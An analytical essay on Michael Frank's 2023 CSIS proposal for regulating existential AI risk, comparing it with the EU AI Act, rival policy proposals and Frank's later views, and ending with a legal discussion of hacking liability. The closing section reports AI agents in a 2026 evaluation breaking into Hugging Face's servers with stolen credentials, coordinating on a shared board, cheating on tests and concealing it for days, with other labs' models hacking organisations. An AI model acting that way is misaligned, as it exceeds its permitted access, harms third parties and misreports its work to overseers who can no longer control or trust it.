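# Michael Frank's 2023 CSIS proposal on existential risk from AI and innovation

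## What Frank proposed in July 2023

On 10 July 2023 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a bipartisan national security think tank in Washington, published *Managing Existential Risk from AI without Undercutting Innovation*, a short commentary by Michael Frank. Frank was then a senior fellow at its Wadhwani Center for AI and Advanced Technologies. He argues that US regulation of artificial intelligence should begin with the gravest dangers and close only obvious gaps in the law, leaving most other matters to existing agencies and courts.

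Existential risk means a risk of human extinction, or of a disaster from which humanity could not recover. Catastrophic risk is broader and covers very large harm, such as mass deaths, whether or not it ends humanity. Frank uses "existential risk", "extinction risk" and "AI catastrophes" without distinguishing them. The distinction matters because a rule might well make a mass-casualty attack less likely without changing the risk of extinction.

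Frank was writing about six weeks after the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, released the Statement on AI Risk on 30 May. The statement is a single sentence that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" and ranked it with nuclear war and pandemics. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, put the number of signatories at more than 350. The statement could attract that many people partly because it committed them to no particular policy. Frank opens his proposal with the statement and tries to supply a policy for it.

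On 14 June the European Parliament adopted its version of the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions (European Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2023). This was a negotiating position, and Peters (2023), in *European Parliament Reaches Agreement on its Version*, expected the law to apply in 2025 at the earliest. The draft sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans some outright, including social scoring, which rates people by their behaviour or personality, and real-time biometric identification in public places. The European Parliament's *EU AI Act* gives another example, a voice-activated toy that encourages dangerous behaviour in children. High-risk uses, the next category, carry heavy obligations. The Parliament had expanded this category to include systems that help run water and electricity supplies, watch students for cheating, decide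 who may have health insurance, or recommend posts on the largest social media platforms. Limited-risk and minimal-risk uses carry much lighter obligations or none.

A week after that vote, Senator Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, came to CSIS to announce his SAFE Innovation Framework, a set of goals for American AI legislation. CSIS's Wadhwani AI Center published the speech and Frank's commentary nineteen days apart. SAFE stands for security, accountability, (democratic) foundations and explainability, and innovation was to be the "North Star" above all four. According to the transcript from CSIS (2023), Schumer also planned a series of AI Insight Forums, closed working sessions between senators and outside experts, and named a group of two Democrats and two Republicans to lead the work.

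Frank takes up much of this. Schumer asked how to keep competition open to everyone and "not just the few, big, powerful companies", and Frank makes that his first principle. Extinction is not among Schumer's four goals and came up only as the subject of one planned forum, on doomsday scenarios, but Frank makes it his starting point. He does not mention that Schumer said he would work towards "comprehensive legislation", which is awkward because Frank objects to the Europeans' approach for being comprehensive.

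### The complaint about the European draft

Frank calls the Act "a comprehensive package, which is also its main weakness". He argues that rules cutting across every sector will do little about existential risk or catastrophes and will limit AI's benefits.

The complaint about catastrophe is fair when applied to the risk classes. They cover a system based on its use, such as screening insurance applicants, whereas the people who signed the Statement feared what a very capable general system might do in almost any use. But the Parliament had added separate rules for foundation models, which are large models that other developers adapt to many tasks. Frank mentions only one small piece of these rules, the requirement that generative models disclose that they are not human, which he calls sensible. The Parliament had already announced in a May press release, *AI Act*, that providers of foundation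 models would have to assess and mitigate risks and register in an EU database.

Article 28b of the draft required a provider to show before release, through testing and analysis, that it had identified and reduced reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. The provider also had to design the model for appropriate levels of safety, cybersecurity and "corrigibility" (roughly, how easily people can correct a system), and to assess those levels by methods such as evaluation with independent experts. *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) counted 22 requirements on these providers in all. Article 28b does not mention extinction, and lawyers could argue for years over "reasonably foreseeable". Even so, a duty to test a general model for safety before release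 comes closer to preventing a catastrophe than most of what Frank suggests for the United States.

His complaint about lost benefits is better supported. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The EU AI Act needs a definition of high risk foundation models*, objected that Article 28b applied to models regardless of their capability. On that reading, it covered GPT-J and T5, two modest older language models, and perhaps anyone who fine-tuned an existing model and shared the result for free. Fines ran up to €10 million or 2% of a company's worldwide turnover. The post's writer says they are not an expert in the law, but Article 28b does expressly include models under free and open-source licences.

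Bommasani and colleagues were less worried about the burden. They graded ten providers on 12 of the 22 requirements, for a maximum of 48 points. Only Hugging Face/BigScience reached 75%, while Anthropic, AI21 Labs and Aleph Alpha scored below 25%. But taking the better of OpenAI's and Hugging Face/BigScience's scores on each requirement gave a total of 42 points, so they concluded that compliance was feasible. They concede that the 12 requirements leave out some of the most substantive ones, and they were grading major providers and their flagship models. Three people with a fine-tuned model could be unable to comply with a law that OpenAI can meet, which is what Frank's first principle warns against.

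### Four principles

That principle concerns regulatory moats, rules whose cost or difficulty protects established companies from new competitors. Frank notes that DeepMind and OpenAI, then 12 and 7 years old, led because their work was good. If they still lead in twenty years, he wants it to be because they deliver safe and transformative AI better than anyone else. Many of the companies that will matter most may not exist yet, just as Google, Netflix and Facebook came years after the World Wide Web opened to the public.

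The one measure Frank attaches to the principle does not quite fit it. He asks the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, to clarify which mergers and acquisitions of AI companies it would regard as anticompetitive. That might stop a large company from buying its rivals, but it would not prevent a regulatory moat, which is a safety rule that only a large company can afford to follow. The principle works better as a limit on the rest of the programme, and Frank applies it that way once, when he confines a new management duty to companies above some threshold of size or risk.

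Frank also says Congress should make sure that society benefits from AI. He points to research on nuclear fusion and on drugs for rare diseases, but proposes no measure. He argues that stifling innovation out of fear would be as bad a mistake as leaving AI without rules. That is a sensible rule of thumb for most technologies, but it suits existential risk poorly because extinction, unlike a bad regulation, can't be reversed. Frank could reply that the danger is improbable and that delaying medicines is certain to cause deaths, but that reply would need some estimate of the probability, and he gives none.

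Frank's "quick wins" come from sector-specific regulation, in which the agency already in charge of a field, such as medicine or aviation, makes the rules for AI in that field. Statutes on children's privacy, securities and aviation "do not evaporate just because an AI algorithm is involved". In February 2019 President Trump ordered federal agencies to draw up plans for regulating AI. By December 2022 only 5 of the 41 major agencies had done so, and only the Department of Health and Human Services had produced a thorough plan. This is the best-documented failure in the commentary, and it leads directly to Frank's remedy, which is for Congress to set deadlines and broad goals and to pay for expertise where agencies lack it.

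The remaining principle, which gives the piece its title, is to resolve "obvious gaps in existing law" in ways that ease concern about existential risk. Frank never says which gaps he means. His one worked example of AI and the law is a program that hacks into a computer, which he thinks existing law already covers.

### Why begin with extinction

Frank admits that it may seem counterintuitive to start with the largest and least certain danger, and he gives three reasons for doing so.

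One is political. Frank argues that existential risk had caught the attention of both parties, and that this support would erode if Congress began with issues on which they disagree. His evidence is Schumer's bipartisan group of senators and a remark by Darrell West of the Brookings Institution about a Senate hearing on 16 May. But West had noticed agreement on disclosure and on guardrails "that safeguard basic human values", which concern AI regulation in general rather than existential risk. Frank could have cited a more relevant figure from the press release for the Statement, where the Center for AI Safety mentioned a poll in which 61% of Americans thought AI a threat to humanity's future, although public concern does not establish that a Senate majority would agree.

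Frank also argues that a small risk of extinction deserves attention, and he compares it to the risk from asteroids. He writes that NASA has spent $150 million a year to find and track large asteroids that could threaten Earth. The total is about right, since Popular Science's *It’s not sci-fi* gives the same sum for NASA's planetary defence office as of 2022, but NASA did not spend all of it on finding and tracking. According to *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* (Dreier, 2019), $98 million of the $157 million budget for 2019 went to DART, a spacecraft that NASA built to crash into an asteroid and shift its orbit, and $59 million went to observation.

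The history of the funding supports the argument less well than the total does. In 2005 Congress ordered NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across by 2020, but provided no money for it. For five years the search received less than $4 million a year. Dreier says funding later grew because the search became useful to other causes, first to plans for sending astronauts to an asteroid and then to a Maryland laboratory that needed a new mission. The case for searching had been just as good before the funding grew. By April 2025 NASA had found about 45% of these objects, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025), and one full-time civil servant oversaw the planetary defence office. But a single new detection telescope, NEO Surveyor, has since received $300 million for fiscal year 2026,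 according to The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget*.

A more basic difficulty with the asteroid comparison is that nobody makes asteroids, so governments have no one to regulate and can only spend public money on detection and defence. The comparison therefore supports a federal budget for measuring what AI systems can do. It supports duties on private companies much less directly, because those duties involve questions of cost and competition that don't arise with asteroids. Astronomers can also count the objects in one part of the sky and estimate how many remain, but nobody can make a similar count for AI.

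The comparison suggests a proposal that Frank does not make, for a public office that tests AI models and must report when a result crosses a stated line. NASA must notify the White House, Congress and other departments when an object more than 10 metres across has at least a 1% chance of hitting Earth. It did so in January 2025 for the asteroid 2024 YR4, and within weeks further observations had reduced the estimated risk to almost nothing.

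Frank's last reason is that starting with the most egregious harms helps to prevent over-regulation, because lawmakers can then tailor further rules to need. He adds that norms, markets and "architecture" (the design of the technology itself) constrain behaviour as well as law does. The reasoning holds if a narrow subject leads to light rules, but a narrow subject can also be heavily regulated, as nuclear weapons are. A legislature that took extinction seriously might well require developers to get official permission before training a powerful model, which would be a heavier burden than most of the European draft.

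### The recommendations

"There is a dearth of mature ideas for limiting extinction risk," Frank concedes, and he leaves much of the work to the Insight Forums. The Senate did hold a forum on the subject, and Omaar (2023), in *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, addressed a session with "Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios" in its title. The table lists all of Frank's concrete suggestions. Its last column is a judgement about the kind of harm each measure would mainly affect.

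| Recommendation | Who would act | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Clarify which mergers and acquisitions of AI companies are anticompetitive | Federal Trade Commission | Market power |
| Develop technical and management safeguards against existential risk | Senate AI Insight Forums | Existential risk |
| Draw on Bing's conversation limit for a technical requirement on all companies | The forums; Frank names no enforcer | Erratic chatbot output |
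| Require a chief AI safety officer at companies above a size or risk threshold | Congress | Existential and catastrophic risk |
| Certify the people who manage the most advanced research at company and government laboratories | Frank names no certifying body | Existential and catastrophic risk |
| Set deadlines and broad goals for agencies' AI plans | Congress | Ordinary harms, field by field |
| Write sector-specific rules and explain how existing rules apply to AI | Federal agencies | Ordinary harms, field by field |
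| Strengthen the workforce of agencies that lack AI experts | Congress | Capacity to regulate |
| Require campaign advertisements to disclose AI-generated content | Federal Election Commission | Deception of voters |
| Require large language models above a certain size to carry disclosures about their risks and limits | Consumer Product Safety Commission | Consumers' misplaced trust |
| Extend export controls to bar entities from countries such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from US-based language models, open-source models and data | Department of Commerce | National security |
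| Settle who is liable in complex or marginal cases | Courts | Any harm that reaches trial |

Frank words some proposals more firmly than others. He writes that the forums "should" develop safeguards, agencies "should" write rules and Congress "should" set deadlines. He uses only "could" for the safety officer and the certificates, the two management measures aimed at the largest dangers.

Frank's one example of a technical safeguard, Microsoft's limit on the length of conversations with its Bing chatbot, is weak. Microsoft introduced the limit early in 2023 after the chatbot produced strange replies, mostly towards the end of long conversations. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* explains that very long sessions can "confuse the underlying chat model" and sets a cap of 5 turns per session and 50 per day, a turn being one question and one reply. The cap was a temporary fix to a product still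 being tested. By 1 June, nearly six weeks before Frank presented it as a basis for regulation, Microsoft had raised it to 30 turns per session and 300 per day, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (2023). A regulator who had copied the original number into a rule in February would have been enforcing an obsolete limit by summer. Frank may have admired the method of seeing when a system fails and restricting it at that point. That is a fair lesson about monitoring, but it is hard to see how shorter conversations would hinder a system capable of causing a catastrophe.

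Frank's examples of certification do not match his proposal either. He wants to certify the people who manage cutting-edge research on artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most intellectual work about as well as humans). He compares this with AS9100 in aerospace and with biosafety levels in research on infectious diseases. AS9100 is a quality-management standard, and auditors certify organisations against it. A biosafety level describes a laboratory's containment and working practices, which become stricter as the pathogens become more dangerous. Taken seriously, both comparisons support a stronger measure than Frank's, namely inspecting laboratories and requiring more of them as their models become more dangerous. Training managers is cheaper and keeps barriers to entry low, but it does not fix a laboratory's poor security.

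Frank also mentions the National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that recommends clear lines of accountability. His sentence about it has no main verb, so it is unclear what he wanted Congress to do with the framework.

The quick wins mostly address ordinary harms. A label on a campaign advertisement protects voters from a fake video, and a warning on a chatbot may stop someone from trusting bad advice. Both may be worth having, but neither would slow an engineered pandemic. Export controls, which bar or license the supply of technology to foreign countries or persons, come closest to addressing the larger danger, because they might keep a powerful model from a hostile state. But Frank extends them to open-source models, which anyone can download, and does not explain how a developer could publish a model and still withhold it from four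 countries. If developers responded by no longer publishing models, newcomers who build on open models would suffer first, which would conflict with his first principle.

Frank's proposals can fairly be summarised as targeted oversight of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), though he does not use that phrase. He writes of companies "above a certain size or risk threshold", and for the chatbot disclosures he lists four possible measures of size (user reach, financial backing, scale of training data, sophistication of the model) without putting a number on any of them. He does not call for testing models for dangerous capabilities, or for a licensing regime, in which a developer needs official permission before training or releasing a model. The European draft that he criticises did require testing, but its weakness was that it set no capability threshold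 below which developers were exempt.

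## Reception and rival proposals

Frank's CSIS commentary appears to have drawn no published reply, and no later work citing it has been found, though a law review footnote or a mention in congressional testimony may still turn up. Senate staff read many short commentaries that they never cite, so the lack of citations is weak evidence that Congress ignored this one.

The proposal's influence would most likely appear in the AI Insight Forums, to which Frank had left much of the work. Omaar submitted a statement with fifteen endnotes to the December 2023 forum on doomsday scenarios, and none of them refers to Frank, but she was only one of many participants.

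Other people were working on the same question that summer without reference to Frank. Some of the best-known proposals appeared before his commentary or on the same day, so they can't have been responses to it. They are still useful for judging it because they contradict assumptions he takes for granted.

### Standards, reporting and perhaps licences

Frank wrote that mature ideas for limiting extinction risk were scarce. Four days earlier, on 6 July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) had set out a detailed programme. Its 24 contributors came from universities, think tanks and AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though they did not necessarily all endorse every claim. The paper deals with severe risks to public safety, and so with catastrophe more than extinction, but one of its examples is a model that evades human control.

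Anderljung and colleagues want regulators to act before a model is in wide use. A model can acquire a dangerous ability that its developers neither predicted nor noticed, and after release nobody can reliably stop people from misusing it. It can also spread quickly, through theft or open publication, to people who remove its safeguards. Anderljung and colleagues therefore want to regulate the development of models that could do harm too serious for later remedies to be sufficient. Frank relies on such remedies for the hard cases, and also on sector-specific regulation, which they think is valuable but likely to miss some of the most severe risks.

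Under their programme, experts, developers and consumer representatives would help write safety standards, developers would report to the government, and an authority might get powers to enforce the standards. Developers would test a model for dangerous abilities and for how well people can control it, and outside experts would check the work. The results would determine whether the developer could release the model. A chatbot that answers school biology questions would need no extra restrictions. If an assistant could design a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic and order its manufacture, the developer should withhold it and consider deleting it.

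Anderljung and colleagues turn to licensing last and would reserve it for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches look inadequate. They say that licensing the models of 2023 could be an excessive burden. A deployment licence would work roughly like approval for medicines. They add that a development licence might also be needed, because thieves can steal a model before its release and a company can use one internally without releasing it. One of their precedents is the federal programme for dangerous pathogens, which requires laboratories to register and accept inspections. Frank also borrowed from biosafety, but only to suggest certificates for staff.

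They thought self-regulation would not be enough. Anderljung and Anton Korinek returned to this point in Lawfare in January 2024, citing the recent turmoil on OpenAI's board as a sign of self-regulation's shortcomings.

Like Frank, they worry that regulation can strengthen established companies. They also concede that licensing could centralise power, and they suggest subsidies to help smaller developers comply. They also discuss exempting any model trained with fewer than about 10^26 arithmetic operations. Training above that threshold is expensive, so developers who did it could probably afford to comply. The threshold would need regular revision, however, because better algorithms produce more capable models with the same amount of computing, and someone could take an open model just below the threshold and train it further.

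With such an exemption, a three-person team with a fine-tuned model would probably never deal with the regulator. The barrier to entry would instead affect companies trying to join the leading developers. That also conflicts with Frank's first principle, since he wanted today's leaders to remain open to challenge. But his own threshold for appointing a safety officer raises the same problem on a smaller scale.

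### The European law in its final form

The AI Act that the EU adopted in 2024 differs from the draft that Frank criticised. It sets two levels of duty for general-purpose models. Providers must generally document their models, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for free and open-source models.

The Act places heavier duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", which it ties to the most advanced capabilities and to large-scale effects on health, safety, fundamental rights or society. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure Anderljung and colleagues discussed. Providers must evaluate these models, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, and must reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from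 theft. The Act's recitals mention chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and failures of human control.

These duties began to apply in August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce them by evaluating models, restricting their sale and fining providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

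The EU's AI Act answers much of Frank's complaint that a comprehensive law would do little about catastrophes, because it now includes duties aimed at the most capable models. It is too early to tell whether these duties work, since the Commission has had the power to enforce them for only four months. The Act's threshold also helps with his complaint about lost benefits, because it exempts small models like GPT-J and T5 from the heaviest duties. He could still object to the rest of the Act, which regulates uses of AI across many fields.

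### Doubts about extinction as a guide to policy

Omaar, an analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, told the Senate forum that talk of "God-like AI" was a way of polarising the subject. She compared it with the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. It did not, and she thinks halting physics research over that possibility would have been misguided. But physicists had better grounds for reassurance than AI researchers do, because cosmic rays had been striking the Earth at higher energies for billions of years without harm, and there is no comparable record for advanced AI.

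Omaar argues that policymakers will have to contend with the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), because experts disagree about it and policymakers can't know which of them are right. She proposes an institute modelled on SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, that would define AGI, devise tests for it and plan whom to alert if somebody built it. Companies could take part voluntarily, and whistleblowers could report to the institute. She prefers this to an international panel like the one on climate change, because research on AI safety is too young to support a sound consensus.

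Frank would put at least a few duties on companies immediately, whereas Omaar would first find out whether there is anything to respond to. Her proposed institute resembles the testing office that his asteroid comparison suggests. One weakness of the institute is that a company, unlike a distant civilisation, can avoid being observed by declining to join a voluntary scheme. Another is that a model might help someone make a pathogen long before it met anyone's definition of AGI.

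Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute, objects more fundamentally. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023), published a month before Frank's proposal, he argued that people use "existential risk" too loosely and that governments should generally let developers innovate without asking permission. He says blocking new technology is itself dangerous because it deprives society of tools against other threats. He would rely mainly on existing law, informal norms and constant communication between countries and developers. In a September 2023 post on the blog Technology Liberation Front, he called authoritarian government control over computation and science "a very real existential risk" and described the danger from powerful AGI as hypothetical.

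Frank agrees with much of this, including the value of norms and existing law, but unlike Thierer, he would make extinction the starting point for legislation. Thierer does accept precaution in some cases. He thinks it is best justified when a harm is, among other things, highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible or catastrophic. Extinction would be irreversible and catastrophic, so the two disagree about how probable it is, and neither gives a figure.

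Thierer also draws a lesson from the Cold War. In 1951 Bertrand Russell predicted that human life might end before the century did unless a single government held all the major weapons. No world government emerged, and humanity survived. But the nuclear powers did not rely on informal norms alone. Thierer says international efforts helped reduce the stock of nuclear weapons from more than 63,000 in the 1980s to fewer than 14,000, though he notes that the cost of making them may explain part of the restraint.

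Howard (2023), the most original of these critics, takes the danger seriously and concludes that controls would make it worse. His *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, published on the same day as Frank's commentary, began as a critical review of *Frontier AI Regulation*. Howard argues that a general-purpose model, like a computer or a pen, can serve almost any purpose, so nobody can guarantee that it will never do harm. The only way to give a guarantee is to offer people a restricted service instead of the model itself, which leaves the full model in the hands of a few companies' staff.

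Howard thinks such rules are unnecessary if AI turns out to be only moderately powerful, and that we could live with the damage. If it becomes the most powerful technology in history, he thinks the people with full access could become more powerful than any state. Others would then have a strong incentive to steal the models, which are just files of numbers. He would rather publish models openly so that many people can find threats and build defences against them.

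Howard and Frank both fear entrenched companies and rely on liability, but they disagree about the European draft. Howard approves of regulating high-risk applications, which Frank considered the draft's main weakness. Howard would also require disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and would secure equipment such as DNA printers. He opposes regulating development, arguing that a model can't hurt anyone until somebody uses it.

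That last step overlooks that a developer can use a model internally, and a thief can take it, before any rule about public use applies. Open publication also gives attackers and defenders the same model, so Howard's case depends on defenders benefiting more from it, which Anderljung and colleagues list as an open question. Howard also relied on having time to learn, citing a forecast of a less than 1% chance of transformative AGI by 2043. Progress over the past three years makes that figure hard to defend.

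### Limits on what anyone may build

Campaigners for stricter limits thought all of this too weak. In 2023 they proposed a global cap on the computing power that anyone may use to train a single model. Developers make models more capable by training them with more computing power, a practice known as scaling. The campaigners argued that developers should not keep scaling towards systems that they can't show to be safe. They could quote developers in support. Sam Altman of OpenAI had described the bad outcome as "lights out for all of us", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10–25%, a risk that no regulator would accept when approving an aircraft. Supporters add that a cap set near the level used for the most advanced models would leave most work on AI unaffected.

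Frank rejects the choice between banning AI and doing nothing. A cap on AI models need not create the regulatory moat he worries about, because the leading developers would have to stop at the cap while newcomers could catch up. But it could limit the benefits of AI, which also concern him, since some new medicines might depend on models above the cap.

The usual objection is that a cap would be hard to enforce. Thierer argues that most nations would not agree to hold back while their rivals advance, and that computing power is harder to track than uranium. Howard adds that people could pool their home computers to train a model, though he admits this would be hard to organise on a large scale. He also estimates that GPT-4 cost around $100 million to train. As long as frontier models cost that much, a cap would mostly affect large data centres, which are hard to hide. Thierer's point about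 rival nations is the stronger objection, because if only some countries observed a cap, the others would take the lead.

The idea has since reached Congress in a different form, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The 2023 proposal limited what went into training systems, while this one bans systems by their traits, so the bill depends heavily on how well those traits are defined. The obvious complaint is that it would criminalize existing AI, as the title of Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) claims. As an American statute, it also can't solve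 the problem of rivals abroad.

### Frank's later view

Frank has since left CSIS. According to the Wilson Center's *Michael Frank*, he is now a visiting fellow at the Wilson Center and runs Radiant Intel, a company he co-founded that uses AI agents to analyse geopolitical and economic risk. ITIF's *Michael Frank* lists a December 2025 panel on open-source AI, held on Capitol Hill. His next major statement on regulation was on the same subject. In *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI*, he argues against restricting open models. The essay is undated, but he mentions DeepSeek V4 Flash, which puts it in 2026.

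Frank is still concerned about start-ups. He argues that open models save them money, citing Lindy, an AI assistant whose makers replaced one of Anthropic's closed models with a cheaper open one from China. He now runs a small AI company himself, so he has first-hand knowledge of the issue and a stake in it. He left licensing out of his 2023 recommendations, but now warns that a licensing regime would effectively close all models.

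His position on foreign access has changed considerably. In 2023 he wanted export controls to cover American open-source models. He now argues that foreign open models will remain available whatever the United States does to its own developers, and he criticises Washington's hostility to Chinese open models. He neither mentions his earlier suggestion nor explains the change. Events may partly explain it, since export controls are based on the assumption that the valuable models are American, and by 2026 American start-ups were choosing Chinese ones.

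Frank's larger change of position is on catastrophic risk. In 2023 he wanted Congress to begin with extinction risk. He now calls the belief that large language models could cause catastrophes "a niche view within Silicon Valley" and denies that experts widely share it. He names Anthropic and some think-tank analysts as the main opponents of open models. He writes that virtually everyone else in the industry, including Microsoft, Google and Nvidia, supports open models and does "not believe in the risks purportedly associated with LLMs".

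Frank is right that open models have powerful supporters. In August, Microsoft (2026) published a letter arguing that American leadership depends on a strong, open ecosystem rather than on one frontier model. But a company can support open models and still think AI is dangerous. The head of Google DeepMind signed the Statement on AI Risk, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

Frank might answer that the signatories were worried about future systems, not today's language models, and that a list of signatures is not a survey. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is harder to dismiss. Bengio chaired it and more than 100 experts contributed. They cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control, and acknowledge that experts disagree about how likely loss of control is. They also report that several developers added safeguards to new language models in 2025 because testing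 could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. Frank may think these experts and companies are mistaken, but "niche" does not describe them accurately.

Frank's argument about biological weapons is better than his head count. An attacker needs practical skill, a laboratory, materials and a supplier willing to make the DNA. Text from a chatbot provides none of these, and closed models can give much of the same text. These points support controls on laboratories and suppliers, but they don't show that open and closed models are equally risky. A company can cut off a suspicious user of its closed model, while nobody can recall an open model after it is published. The argument also hardly applies to cyberattacks, which don't require a laboratory. For those, Frank relies on the claim that open models help defenders find and patch weaknesses faster.

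Frank concludes that Congress should strengthen biosecurity controls directly and not restrict open models. Unlike his 2023 commentary, this proposal at least addresses a specific gap in the law. Closing that gap would reduce a catastrophic risk even if he is right that language models add little to it.

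## Can existing law and courts deal with harm done by AI?

Frank's example of a program that hacks into a computer is the best place to test his trust in existing law. In his CSIS commentary he calls it reasonable to assume that the program's developer, the person instructing it, or both would be liable under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US federal law against hacking. Congress need not decide which of them, because judges can do so "through discovery, trial, and appeal". (Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit at which each side must hand over relevant evidence.)

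Frank assumes that somebody would be liable and leaves open only who. That assumption turned out to be doubtful three years later, when AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by taking actions on computers with little or no human direction) broke into other organisations' computers although nobody had told them to.

### The elements of the hacking law

For the offence closest to Frank's example under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, a prosecutor must prove that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, or exceeded their authorisation, and obtained information from it. Under Justice Department guidance quoted in Johnson's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026), prosecutors must be ready to show that the defendant knew, when acting, why the access was unauthorised. Another offence covers reckless damage to a computer, but it also requires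 intentional unauthorised access.

Courts have applied the statute to a runaway program. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next, and it crashed far more machines than he had expected. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991. He had intended the worm to get into computers without authorisation, and prosecutors did not have to prove that he also intended the damage.

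The CFAA also lets victims sue for compensation, though they usually must show losses of at least $5,000 within a year. When Frank was writing, OpenAI already faced such a claim in the *Class Action Complaint* (2023), which sixteen people filed on 28 June in a privacy case unrelated to agents. A civil plaintiff only has to show that the claim is more likely true than not, whereas a prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. But the plaintiff still has to prove a violation, including intentional access, and the statute doesn't allow suits over negligently designed software. Victims of a merely careless company must therefore rely on other laws, mostly state laws.

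### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They used stolen credentials to get information they needed for a task. Chris Painter, president of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity evaluation (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, and about 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face.

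According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that on 21 July OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the attack.

Other companies soon disclosed similar incidents. Anthropic said its models had hacked into three organisations during testing. Meta said a "misconfiguration" had let a model reach the internet, where it hacked another company, and Google made a similar disclosure, according to Tucker (2026) in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*. Tucker does not name the victims in these cases. At the September hearing, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, listed further targets of recent attacks,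 including the US Commerce and Education departments, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Australian government, according to 葉 (2026) in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (in Chinese).

Federal officials responded cautiously. Kash Patel, the FBI director, told Congress that the bureau should pursue people who create such models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". Todd Blanche, the attorney general, said the Justice Department would investigate anyone associated with AI who broke criminal law. A White House executive order cited the CFAA and directed prosecutors to pursue people who use AI to break into computers. None of this was clearly aimed at a company whose tests had gone wrong. On 29 September, the White House announced safety commitments signed by the companies' executives, which President Trump called "morally binding", according to Roll Call's *Senators debate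 liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). No prosecutor appears to have charged any of the four companies by early December.

### Where intent fails

Most of the CFAA's elements are clearly present in the Hugging Face case. The agents entered Hugging Face's servers and obtained confidential information without the company's consent, and a stolen credential does not count as authorisation. Since OpenAI was running the agents for its own purposes, a prosecutor could also argue that OpenAI itself accessed the servers.

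Intent is much harder to prove. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to enter Hugging Face, and if OpenAI's account is right, nobody there knew about the attack while it was happening. Some of the agents came closer to the required state of mind than any employee. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes a legal complaint in which one agent's output describes the plan as "clearly infrastructure hacking". But prosecutors can't charge an agent, and Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, told Tucker that an agent's intentions would be "pretty hard to attribute to the companies". Leonard Bailey, who once headed the cybersecurity unit in the department's computer crime section, told Johnson he would not be looking at a CFAA charge under the current statute.

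Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in any of the long reports on what happened at OpenAI, it would read like a criminal indictment that included the defendant's own confession.

Ohm's comparison to human employees shows how serious the conduct was, but it also supplies the missing element, intent. An employee can form an intent, and federal courts attribute it to the employer if the employee was doing the job and acting at least partly for the employer's benefit. Even with human employees, the second condition might be in doubt. Painter testified that the agents had found ways to cheat on OpenAI's tests and spent days concealing it, and that the attack on Hugging Face was an offshoot of this effort. An employee who did that would look disloyal. Ohm also told the senators that the need to prove intent,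 a standard written for humans, could limit what hacking laws can do.

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, thinks repeated incidents change a company's legal position. He told Johnson that only the first company whose agents did this could say it had not known they were capable of it, and that after a few incidents, the next is at least "knowing". This is a persuasive argument about blame, but it fits the CFAA less well. A company that knows its agents sometimes break into computers knows about a risk, which is normally enough for recklessness, but the Justice Department's guidance calls for awareness of the facts that made a particular access unauthorised.

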